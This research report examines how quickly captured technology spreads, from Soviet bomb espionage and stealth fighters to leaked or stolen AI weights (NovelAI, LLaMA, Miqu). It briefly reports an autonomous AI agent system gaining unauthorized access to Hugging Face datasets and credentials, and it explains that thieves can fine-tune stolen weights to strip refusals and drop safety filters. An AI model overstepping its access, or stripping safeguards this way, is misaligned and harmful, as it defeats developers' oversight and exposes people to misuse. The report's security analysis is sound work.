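# How fast capabilities spread after capture, and what this means for the security of AI model weights

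## What capture means and how its effects are timed

Capture means getting hold of a rival's device, software or AI model without the rival's consent, through seizure, theft, a leak or the recovery of wreckage. States recovered enemy encryption machines during the Second World War and studied each other's aircraft and missiles during the Cold War. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now also worry about capture, because much of what they have spent has gone into producing one kind of file, a model's weights. Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that together with the model's code produce its behaviour.

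Anyone protecting model weights needs to know how soon a thief who copied them would have the capability. Whether the answer is tonight or in five years greatly changes how much to spend on security. People disagree about the answer partly because they are timing different things, so it helps to establish what a captor can obtain and which dates to compare.

### What a captor can get hold of

Capturing a physical object gives the captor a single specimen. The captor can put a seized tank back into service or dismantle a radar to see how it works, but building a second tank requires metal, machine tools and workers who know how to use them. An engineer can measure the thickness of an armour plate but may still have to guess how the mill made it. A design (drawings and specifications) gives the captor dimensions and materials, but no working example to fly, fire or compare with a copy.

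Anyone who has a program can copy it in seconds, without a factory, and run it on any suitable computer. But a tool that exploits a particular flaw stops working on machines whose owners have fixed it.

A trained model is as easy to copy as other software, but it differs from most software in ways that affect timing. Samuel White, a researcher in military law, describes two of these differences in the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026). First, the captor can retrain a model on its own data and build it into unrelated weapons, so the model may be more useful a year after capture than on the day. Second, many military systems rely on cloud servers, so a drone recovered from the battlefield may carry only a fraction of what made it effective, while a raid on a server room could yield several models and no weapon. White bases his argument on how such systems work, not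 on documented captures.

This report also distinguishes model capture from weight theft because of where the model is located. Model capture means getting hold of a device, such as a drone or phone, that carries a model's weights, while weight theft means copying the weights out of the developer's control. Drones and phones can hold only fairly small models, so model capture will rarely give someone access to the systems that developers guard most closely.

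### Weights and inference

A large AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers, using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the model's output is useful. In a study of how to protect model weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) counts every number learned during training as a weight.

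Inference is running the finished model to produce output. For a chatbot, the computer turns the user's text into numbers, transforms them using the weights in each layer in turn, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights stay the same throughout.

Model weights are stored as a long list of numbers. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary solid-state drive. A copy is identical to the original and does the same things when run with the same code, so a thief does not have to reverse-engineer the model or work through flawed early versions. Copying also leaves the owner's file in place, so no missing file reveals the theft.

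The owner also cannot get stolen copies back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, makes this point about weights that developers publish on purpose, and it applies equally to a thief's copy. Size is the one physical feature of the weights that helps the defender. RAND expects terabytes of data to be easier to monitor on the way out than a small file.

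Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power for inference and the architecture, which is the layout of the network before training. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

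Those prices date from 2024, and the price per token somewhat understates what a thief would spend per answer, since many newer models generate long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Someone who copies only the weights also does not get a commercial product's scaffolding, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

### Delay after capture

The delay after capture is the time from capture to a stated result. A single figure for this delay may refer to any of three results: understanding, a working copy, or use at scale. Captors understand the captured item when they can explain what it does and how. They have a working copy when their version does the original's job. They reach use at scale when they have enough copies, and enough people able to operate them, to change what they can do in practice.

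In an invented example, an army recovers an intact missile in January. Its engineers can explain the guidance system by June, a hand-built copy flies two years after the capture, and regiments have the missile in quantity after six years. Historians could correctly report the delay as five months, two years or six years, depending on which of these events they count as the endpoint.

What counts as reaching each result depends on what the captor holds:

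| Captured thing | Understanding | Working copy | Use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical object | Engineers can explain how it works and where it is weak | A newly built specimen performs like the original | Factories supply it in quantity |
| Design | Engineers can explain why the designers chose as they did | The first article built from the drawings passes its tests | Factories supply it in quantity |
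| Software | Analysts know what the program does and which flaws it uses | The program runs on the captor's machines | Operators use it against many targets |
| Trained model | Researchers know what it can do and where it fails | The model produces output on the captor's chips | The captor has the chips and staff to run it for many tasks at once |

Captors of hardware normally understand it before they copy it, because it is hard to build something nobody can explain. Software and models can be copied before the captor understands them. Bengio and colleagues note that even developers often find it difficult to predict how their models acquire new capabilities or why they behave as they do. A thief could therefore run a stolen model for years without understanding it, as many legitimate users do. This makes the time captors took to understand a device a poor guide to what would happen with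 stolen weights. The time they took to reach use at scale is a better guide, because a thief running one copy on one rack of chips would still need a data centre to serve millions of requests.

### Time saved by capture

A short delay does not show that the capture mattered. For that one needs the time saved by capture, which is how much sooner the captor has the capability than it would have had without the capture:

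$$\text{time saved} = T_{\text{without}} - T_{\text{use}}$$

$T_{\text{use}}$ is the time from capture to use. $T_{\text{without}}$ is the time, also counted from the day of capture, that the captor would have needed to match the capability by other means, such as its own research, purchases, hiring or copying what others publish. Both have to end at the same result, because comparing the time a rival needs to build its first laboratory model with the time it needs to put a stolen model into wide use would make the theft look less valuable than it was.

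A rival two months from finishing an equal model gains at most two months from a theft, however quickly it gets the stolen model running. A state with no programme of its own might spend five years copying a captured weapon and still have it ten years earlier than it would have otherwise. Copying can also lose time if it ties up engineers who would have developed the capability sooner independently. Any time saved or lost is measured for the capability that existed on the day of capture. The owner keeps working after that, so a captor can save years and still be behind.

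$T_{\text{use}}$ is based on real dates, but $T_{\text{without}}$ describes something that did not happen, so every figure for time saved rests on an estimate. For AI, open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download, provide an unusually convenient basis for that estimate. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. On that figure, a thief who would otherwise have downloaded an open-weight model saves less than a year.

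The estimate is rough. It describes 2025 and assumes that somebody keeps publishing strong models, and Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that benchmark results do not reliably predict how useful a system is in the real world.

### How far to trust the record

Historical delays come from a skewed sample. A ministry that spends four years on a captured engine and gives up has little reason to publish the fact, so failed copies seldom appear in the record. Their absence makes copying look faster and more reliable than it was. The absence of secret successes biases the sample the other way. An intelligence agency that reuses a stolen tool gains by keeping quiet, and some of those cases are probably among the fastest. This second gap is likely to be wider for software and models, which can be used without a factory or public display.

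Captors and victims both have reasons to misreport a capture. A captor may present a copy as its own invention, or announce it before it works. A victim may understate a loss to keep customers calm, or exaggerate it to win funding or a prosecution. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, quotes the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, on the threat to national security from theft of "cutting-edge super intelligence technology". The charge concerned the interception of conversations, and OpenAI had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights. Blanche may be right about the general danger, but his statement is not evidence that anyone took a model.

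Security advisers can also have a stake. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked highest for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and, as the paper discloses, could profit if companies followed its advice. RAND had independent reviewers look for that bias. The ranking helps show what security specialists fear, but it includes no count of thefts.

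### The public record on stolen weights

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, although leading AI companies had suffered other break-ins. (Leaks are another matter: RAND noted in 2024 that a model then among the best available had already leaked at least once, and perhaps twice.)

That finding needs qualifying after two breaches at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first notice, the company reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). On 24 October, an intruder reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider.

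Fireworks revised its account on 9 November. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers. The secrets were keys and credentials that give access to other systems. A Chinese report, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), is more specific about the models and lists a few customers' unfinished weights among the data accessed.

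The company has confirmed that outsiders reached model weights without permission. This is still far from the case that worries governments. The weights were unfinished, and none of the reports names the models or shows that the intruders ran or sold them.

The breaches seem to have been ordinary fraud. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the group behind the first breach as financially motivated. Fireworks linked the breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators have seen LLMjacking run up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. It lets criminals use a capable model without obtaining its weights.

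The month between Fireworks' two notices is a reason to treat any early statement with care, including OpenAI's statement about the engineer and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for public download, reported in July that an autonomous AI agent system had gained unauthorized access to some of its internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models, but it had not finished assessing the damage.

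None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its time. This is limited reassurance, because the most capable attackers are the least likely to leave traces or announce a success. RAND judged in 2024 that protecting an internet-connected model against such attackers was not yet feasible.

### Three views of what a theft would do

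There are three views about the effect of stealing a model's weights. The first is that it would be slow, because the thief would have the file but lack the skills, equipment and organisation that made it valuable to its owner. The second is that it would be immediate, because the weights are the finished product and anyone with enough chips can run them. The third is that it would be small, because rivals are close behind and would soon match the model without stealing anything.

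Much of the dispute is about how much of the capability is in what was captured. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains come increasingly from work done after a model's initial training. Some of that work refines the weights, so a thief who stole them would get those improvements too. Other work gives the model more computing power during inference, which a thief would have to obtain separately.

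The captor must supply chips, electricity, software and staff. A state that already runs large data centres has most of these, but a criminal gang has very few.

The length of the developer's lead matters as much as either. If a thief needs six months to put a stolen model to use, that delay is a small part of a ten-year lead but most of an eight-month lead.

The delay that protection can achieve depends on which view is right. If stolen weights are useful immediately, a defender can gain time only by delaying the theft, for instance by capping how much data can leave the system. If the thief also needs scarce chips and skills, restricting those can add delay after the theft. If the lead is eight months, even perfect secrecy keeps the capability from a rival for only that long.

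## The view that captured technology is slow to copy

The fullest argument for slow copying is about weapons, and it appeared before the theft of AI models drew much public concern. It comes from Andrea Gilli, of the NATO Defense College in Rome, and Mauro Gilli, of the Swiss university ETH Zurich, who asked whether a rising power could cheaply close the gap with America by copying its best weapons. Many scholars of international relations assumed that it could, because of what the economist Alexander Gerschenkron called the "advantage of backwardness". A latecomer can use what others paid to discover and avoid their mistakes. Cyber espionage should increase that advantage, since hackers can steal an entire programme's files remotely.

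Gilli and Gilli (2019) accept in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying was fairly easy around 1900. They argue that it has become much harder since, and that stolen files have not offset the added difficulty.

### Why complexity slows copying

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each new part can interfere with the others, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts. If any two parts could clash, an aircraft with 300 parts would have about 45,000 pairs to check, and one with 300,000 would have about 45 billion. Most pairs never come near each other, so these figures only illustrate how the problem grows. Software adds to the problem, and it has grown from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. Margins for error have also shrunk.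 On a stealth aircraft, three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil its concealment from radar.

As weapons became more complex, it became harder for a country to start producing them. Early in the twentieth century a country could turn ordinary factories over to weapons, and Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting work on one. Modern weapons need machines, test sites and specialists that civilian industry doesn't need. Gilli and Gilli call a country's ability to exploit foreign technology its absorptive capacity. This includes experience from earlier projects and the supporting base, meaning the factories, materials, staff and software that a captor must supply itself.

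Their clearest example is the US Navy's quiet submarine propellers. John Walker's spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the Navy made them, but Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough to use it. What happened next helps their case less, because in the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought suitable machines from a subsidiary of Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls.

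The other barrier is tacit knowledge, the skill that people and organisations have but have not written down, which a captured object does not reveal. Engineers use judgement to choose between designs, materials and methods, and they learn which choices work by building and fixing prototypes. Their drawings omit much of this knowledge. Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady of the magazine The Diplomat that stolen designs may be out of date, contain instructions that outsiders find baffling, or leave out how to fit the parts together or make certain materials.

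No single engineer has all of this knowledge. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, an early stealth aircraft, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector could bring only a fraction of what is needed to copy either aircraft. Even Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, who had led the design of some of Lockheed's most advanced aircraft, thought the F-117 would never fly. He was right that its shape was aerodynamically hopeless, but the aircraft flew because other specialists had spent more than twenty years working on computer-assisted flight control.

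Organisations can lose tacit knowledge too. In the 1990s and again in 2005, the United States failed to remake Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads. It had produced the material in the 1980s, but few records survived and almost all the experts had retired or left. Success took ten years and more than $90 million. This is some of the best evidence Gilli and Gilli have. Failed thefts can have many causes, but the United States was copying its own invention, with plenty of money and nobody trying to stop it.

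### Battleships and stealth fighters

They test the argument on two rising powers, comparing Germany's attempt to match Britain's new battleship with China's attempt a century later to match America's stealth fighters. China had nearly everything in its favour, while Germany had much against it, so China should have done better than Germany if globalisation and espionage made copying easier.

Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought in 1906. The ship was faster than earlier battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them, which made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, resisted more capable ships because of their cost. German yards went on developing obsolete designs until late 1905, two years after learning of the all-big-gun idea.

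Germany nevertheless copied Dreadnought within three to five years. It drew heavily on its existing industry. Krupp's armour, for example, was about as effective at 6 inches thick as British plate at 8 inches. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets were about equally accurate, with the British hitting with 2.45 percent of their shells and the Germans with 2.3 percent.

The Germans owed little of this to capture, since they had some access to British designs but mostly failed to use it. The case is better evidence for the value of a strong supporting base than for that of stolen information.

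China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, when its only experience of building combat aircraft was with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Western aerospace companies helped by setting up joint ventures in China, Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble modern fighters, and China obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of US stealth fighters.

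China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the American F-22, which had been in service since 2005. Small wings near the nose and other features at the sides and rear made the J-20 easier to detect, and its engines were underpowered. China had spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 on developing its own fighter engine, and the engine intended for the J-20 had exploded in a ground test.

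Copying also seemed to save little. The J-20 took about twenty years from launch to service, roughly as long as the F-22. Its estimated price was $100 million to $120 million, against $143 million for the American aircraft. (The article calls this a saving of 14 to 20 percent, but those prices work out at 16 to 30 percent.)

The J-20 is an imperfect test of how much theft helps. The known break-ins began about a decade into the programme, and the aircraft was already in testing by 2010, so much of the stolen data probably arrived after Chinese designers had settled the basic shape. Gilli and Gilli themselves stress that engineers can do little to rescue a poor design once they have chosen it. Comparing the J-20 with the F-22, which took twenty years, also doesn't show how much time China saved, because American engineers had already built the F-117 and the F-15 when they started, while China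 started from old Soviet jets. Without foreign help, China might have needed far longer than twenty years, but nobody has a good estimate of how much longer.

### Nuclear weapons and stolen blueprints

Sociologists had applied the idea of tacit knowledge to weapons well before this. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the history of nuclear programmes and designers' recollections. They concluded that designing a bomb depends on knowledge that people have but that equations and diagrams do not capture.

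If all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old, the world would have uninvented nuclear weapons in an important though qualified sense. A state that wanted them back would have to go through something like the original process of invention. A version of the argument published in The Independent compared this with laboratory work, where even an experienced scientist sometimes needs face-to-face teaching or long trial and error to carry out a procedure.

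Designers are not neutral about how much their own judgement matters. The Soviet atomic bomb is a harder test of the view that captured technology is slow to copy, because the Soviets had the American plans.

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave a courier the design of the Fat Man plutonium bomb. That design was the blueprint for the first Soviet bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*, and Soviet scientists also learned from espionage which approaches had failed. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses the theft to illustrate explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy.

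The Soviet Union tested its copy on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after Fuchs handed over the plans. The United States had no design to copy, yet it took just under three years from setting up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 to its first test in July 1945. The Soviet Union was recovering from a ruinous war, which accounts for some of the difference.

The need to produce plutonium limited how fast the Soviet Union could build a bomb. It had to find and mine uranium, then build reactors and chemical plants, and its first production reactor did not start up until June 1948, three years after it had the design. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives an admittedly incomplete list of the supporting base a nuclear state needs, which includes chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, a test site and institutions able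 to manage a large construction project.

Britain was also slow to build a bomb. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and brought home some of the tacit knowledge that Soviet designers lacked, yet Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952.

Historians' estimates of the time espionage saved are mostly short. David Holloway, who wrote a standard history of the Soviet programme, thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies a saving of roughly two or three years. The effect of espionage is hard to separate from that of other help. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, points out that the United States also openly gave the Soviet Union a lot through Lend-Lease, its wartime programme for supplying allies.

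The Soviet bomb therefore supports the claim that copying is slow, though the delay came more from the need for materials and industrial plants than from missing tacit knowledge. It also shows that a slow copy can be worth having, since two years mattered in the early Cold War and Soviet scientists went on to produce their own designs.

### Objections and replies

Mauro Gilli said the most common objection to the Gillis' article came from political scientists who believed that a state with enough will could copy the technology. In response, Gilli told Gady that China had been working on this type of fighter engine since the 1980s and had invested more than $20 billion in the past decade. Its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers had not worked out why.

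Gilli and Gilli replied to two critics in the *Correspondence* of Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), published in *International Security*, the same journal as their original article. One critic was the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose earlier work they had quoted as an example of the view they opposed. Horowitz had warned that closer ties with commercial industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable". That warning is hard to test on stealth, which has almost no civilian use. It applies much better to AI models, which companies build for paying customers and run on commercially available chips. In a later paper for the NATO Defense College, Gilli and Gilli maintained their position, especially for ships and aircraft that have to operate against capable opponents.

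In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, questioned the choice of cases. Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun battleship first but built theirs more slowly. Stealth, by contrast, required new research. Farley suggests precision-guided munitions as a better modern match, because they also combine existing parts, and China seems to have mastered them better than stealth. He adds that the spread of many weapons, including cruise missiles and even nuclear weapons, depends largely on which countries decide to build them.

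The Gillis responded in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, a series of articles in The Diplomat. They wrote that their theory explains why the most advanced weapon of the day has become harder to copy over 150 years, not why some weapons of a given period are easier to copy than others. They also doubted the contrast between Dreadnought and the F-22, since Dreadnought's turbines and fire control were new or still in development, while the F-22 improved on stealth that the F-117 already had.

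This is a fair defence of their historical claim, but it does not answer Farley's practical point. A defender wants to know how hard it would be to copy the particular technology it might lose, and many dangerous technologies are simpler than a stealth fighter.

China's missile forces support Farley's view. *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower* (McCabe, 2026) reports that China had deployed 1,300 medium-range and 550 intermediate-range ballistic missiles by 2025. China also has an air-to-air missile with a somewhat longer range than the latest version of America's AMRAAM. These figures show that a rising power can build such weapons in quantity, but not how much China copied.

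The stealth case also looks different now. McCabe reports that by early 2025 China had produced more than 320 J-20 stealth fighters and was building 120 a year, whereas the United States had stopped at fewer than 200 F-22s. A smaller Chinese stealth fighter, the J-35, is in production, and two newer designs flew in late 2024. However, McCabe describes the J-20 as only partly stealthy and reports that the Chinese consider it inadequate against America's new B-21 bomber. China's own stealth bomber has yet to appear, more than 35 years after the American B-2 first flew.

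Whether this counts as catching up depends on whether the standard is performance or use at scale. In the second part of their reply in The Diplomat (2019), the Gillis argued that second place may be worth little in a contest between aircraft and radar, because a very small defect can let radar detect an aircraft. But China went from starting work on stealth fighters to having hundreds of them in under thirty years, and an opponent has to plan for all of them despite their flaws.

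The Gillis' earlier work on drones is a reason to be cautious about dismissing imperfect copies. Mauro Gilli told Gady that forecasts made between 2012 and 2016 of imminent drone wars had come to look "surreal". But since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have both used drones in enormous numbers. The Gillis had good reasons to think that reliable, networked drones were hard to build and operate, but cheap ones turned out to be useful enough.

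Tacit knowledge can also move with the people who have it. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print circuits on the most advanced chips. Arena's *Stealing Like a State* recounts a December 2025 Reuters report that Chinese engineers had assembled a prototype in Shenzhen with parts salvaged from older ASML machines. Many analysts had expected this to take far longer. Recruiters had offered foreign specialists signing bonuses of up to 5 million yuan, or about $700,000.

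A prototype is still far from a product. ASML itself took fifteen years to go from a prototype to reliable production. Arena concludes that espionage speeds development but is rarely decisive.

### What the view implies for model weights

On this view, a thief who takes an AI model's weights but lacks the developer's staff and infrastructure gains little lasting benefit. Gilli and Gilli expected AI to be difficult to put to military use, because a country would have to invest in many disciplines and learn by trial and error how to build it into its weapons. They did not discuss stolen weights.

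The training data, the records of failed experiments and the people who learned from them also stay with the developer, so the thief cannot readily make the next version, and the stolen model falls behind.

The premise that a captor has to remake the technology does not hold for a trained model, because a thief who copies the weights already has the finished product. China, even with access to 50 terabytes of Pentagon data, still had to design and build an aircraft, and could make mistakes at every step. Training a model takes a great deal of tacit knowledge, but the results of that knowledge are in the weights.

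When Gady asked about 3D printing, Andrea Gilli conceded that it might make some components easier to reproduce, because it puts technical details into code and relies on standard machines, but pointed out that no printer could produce a whole engine or radar. An AI model's file, by contrast, is the whole product, and the standard machines it needs are AI chips.

The stronger premise seems to be that owning a product does not teach anyone to develop its successor. A thief can run stolen weights without learning how to train better ones. But if the model is good at technical work, it could help the thief's engineers adapt it, and perhaps train something better. Gilli and Gilli thought machine learning could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them, though they were writing in 2019 about far weaker systems.

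## The view that stolen weights would work at once

People who expect stolen weights to work at once argue that the weights already contain the results of the developer's tacit knowledge. In their view, anyone with a copy of the weights has the capability, and the only delay is loading the file onto enough chips.

### Why a copy could be enough

Training is a search for a good set of numbers, called weights. It starts from random weights, which produce gibberish, and can take months, during which staff abandon designs that don't work and restart runs that fail. Someone who has the finished weights can use them without repeating this work or understanding how it was done.

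The usual form of the argument comes from a 2024 RAND study, for which RAND interviewed 32 experts. It holds that the weights combine everything that makes an advanced model hard to build, including training data, better algorithms and computing power. Training GPT-4 took an estimated thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year). Someone who steals the weights can skip all of this and pay only to run the model. At RAND's prices, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy nearly 16 trillion tokens of output, or about 12 trillion words.

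RAND also concentrated on weights because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data. Many employees need to know the architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from dealers who also sell to others. So some of what the weights file lacks is easier for a thief to get than the file itself.

Gekker and colleagues put the argument more strongly in July 2026, writing that an adversary with the weights can replicate a model's capabilities while "bypassing the underlying research entirely", and that theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second depends on the owner being years ahead. That is hard to reconcile with Bengio and colleagues' estimate of a lead of less than a year.

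In an August 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Samuel White argues that a military model's weights reflect thousands or perhaps millions of operational decisions, so capturing the model is more like acquiring institutional experience than property. An army that captured a model for spotting vehicles might retrain it on footage from its own front and install it in a different drone.

The captor gets the abilities the model gained from experience, but not a record of why the developers rejected an earlier version or which examples made the model ignore decoys. White also points out that retraining can raise a legal problem. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check whether new weapons are lawful, and a heavily retrained model may count as new. That check could delay a law-abiding army, but not a criminal gang.

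### What a thief gains over a customer

Almost anyone can already pay to use a leading model, so the harm from theft depends on what having the weights adds to that access. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that American developers generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, and that a customer who uses GPT or Claude through an app never possesses the model. Each request goes to computers the developer controls, and the developer can record it, refuse it, or close the customer's account.

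A developer keeps some control even over an intruder who gets access to its service. Fortune (2026) reported in April that outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of its skill at hacking. They seem to have got in through a supplier's systems, had used the model continuously since its release and still had access. That was a serious failure of control, but the group had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could in principle study what it had done and shut it out. If a thief runs the weights on private chips, the developer has no requests to study and no account to close, and the thief can keep using the model after the developer has retired it.

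A thief who has the weights can also remove the model's refusals. Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as for help with building weapons. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so a thief can train the model further on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. Gekker and colleagues report that relatively few examples are enough and that the model keeps its full capabilities. A customer can sometimes get a forbidden answer with a cleverly worded prompt, but the effect is temporary and the developer can block the method once it notices. Developers also run separate filters on requests and answers, which a thief can leave out.

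Removing refusals from models with published weights has become common. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 "uncensored" language models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, and the number of new ones rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. The most common base was Meta's Llama family. The count somewhat overstates how often people have removed refusals, since it includes older models such as GPT-J that were never trained to refuse. GPT-J reportedly powered WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, and no theft was needed because GPT-J's developers had published its weights.

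The remaining advantage is that weights can serve as the base for new models. A thief can train them further on private data, compress them to run on cheaper machines or merge them with another model. Some developers let customers do a little of this, but on the developers' servers and under their rules.

A paying customer gets some things that a thief would lack, such as updates, reliable capacity and scaffolding, though scaffolding can leak too. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Anyone who downloaded that code still had to get the model's answers from Anthropic.

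### NovelAI, October 2022

Three model leaks between 2022 and 2024 show how long outsiders took to start using the weights. The models are weak by today's standards, but the dates are still informative.

NovelAI, a US subscription service for AI-written stories, added an anime image generator on 3 October 2022. It had built the model by training Stable Diffusion, a free image model, on anime pictures. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) reports that hackers broke into NovelAI's server on 6 October and released the model together with its training code. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could then make similar pictures without paying the $10 to $25 a month that NovelAI charged subscribers.

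Hobbyists already had a free program for running Stable Diffusion, written by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111. According to novelai.dev, a Chinese community guide, the developer soon added support for an extra component of NovelAI's system. By 10 October testers had found that the program could run on a graphics card with just 4 gigabytes of memory. A day later a new version included a setting that brought its pictures close to those of the official service. NovelAI accused the developer of stealing code. The developer replied that the disputed code was older than the leak and that NovelAI had been using it.

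The stolen file was identical to the original, but that setting came five days after the leak. A model's output also depends on the software and settings around it, so an exact copy of the file may not produce the same images at first. NovelAI had publicly explained some of these details. In an October 2022 post, it said that models in its training runs had trouble keeping colours separate, especially when they used the last layer of the component that processes the prompt. When asked for the singer Hatsune Miku in a red dress, the model tended to make her hair and eyes red as well.

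The first notable derivative is harder to identify. A popular anime model called Anything V3 appeared in November 2022, and many users believed its maker had mixed in NovelAI's weights, but nobody documented how it was made. A forum post on the model's download page, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, cites a takedown notice that NovelAI's parent company sent to Google on 12 November. The notice concerns copies of the leaked files, so it doesn't show what went into Anything V3. Another user dismissed the post as spam.

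Zhang and colleagues measured the use of a leaked model at scale, which is rare for a leak. Before October 2022, they write, China had no image generator of its own, and policy, language and payment barriers kept people from using foreign ones. The leaked model and tutorials for it then spread quickly on Chinese social media. The researchers used 197,068 orders from Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers commission artists. They compared full-length anime character drawings, which the model was good at, with wallpapers, which it was not. After the leak, the average price of character drawings fell by 64 percent relative to wallpapers and the number of orders rose by 121 percent.

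Those figures are changes in logarithms, which the paper treats as percentages. Converted correctly, they mean that prices fell by about 47 percent and orders more than tripled. The comparison covers only two categories, so the result also includes the effect of anything else that changed demand for character drawings that autumn. Even so, an effect this large within about four months is good evidence that a leaked model can change a market quickly. Skilled people were still needed, at least in that period, since artists who had registered before the leak won 97 percent of the orders that followed.

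### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. A week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan, as The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported. The four models had 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-weight model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 at less than a tenth of its size.

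Outsiders were running the models within days. On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest version on a laptop. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, which they had made by training that version on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for under $600. Meta had intended the weights for researchers like these, so they may not have used the leaked copy. Alpaca still shows that turning someone else's weights into a chatbot took little time and money, and hobbyists soon made similar models.

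*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written the same month, warned that 4chan's users, some of them experienced in harassment campaigns, now had the resources and practical understanding to use language models for impersonation. This was a forecast, and the paper did not document any attack made with LLaMA.

The effect on research was easier to see. Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* recounts that outsiders were gaining ground quickly thanks to LLaMA when a Google engineer argued, in an internal memo that leaked on 4 May, that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage. But in July 2023 Meta published a better family of models, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak of LLaMA's weights therefore saved outsiders about four and a half months, unless it was part of the reason Meta decided to publish.

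### Miqu, January 2024

On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face under the name Miqu. RAND cites a press report from 31 January in which Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed the leak. He said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an old model. According to the report's headline, the model performed close to the level of GPT-4, so people had evidently tested it within three days.

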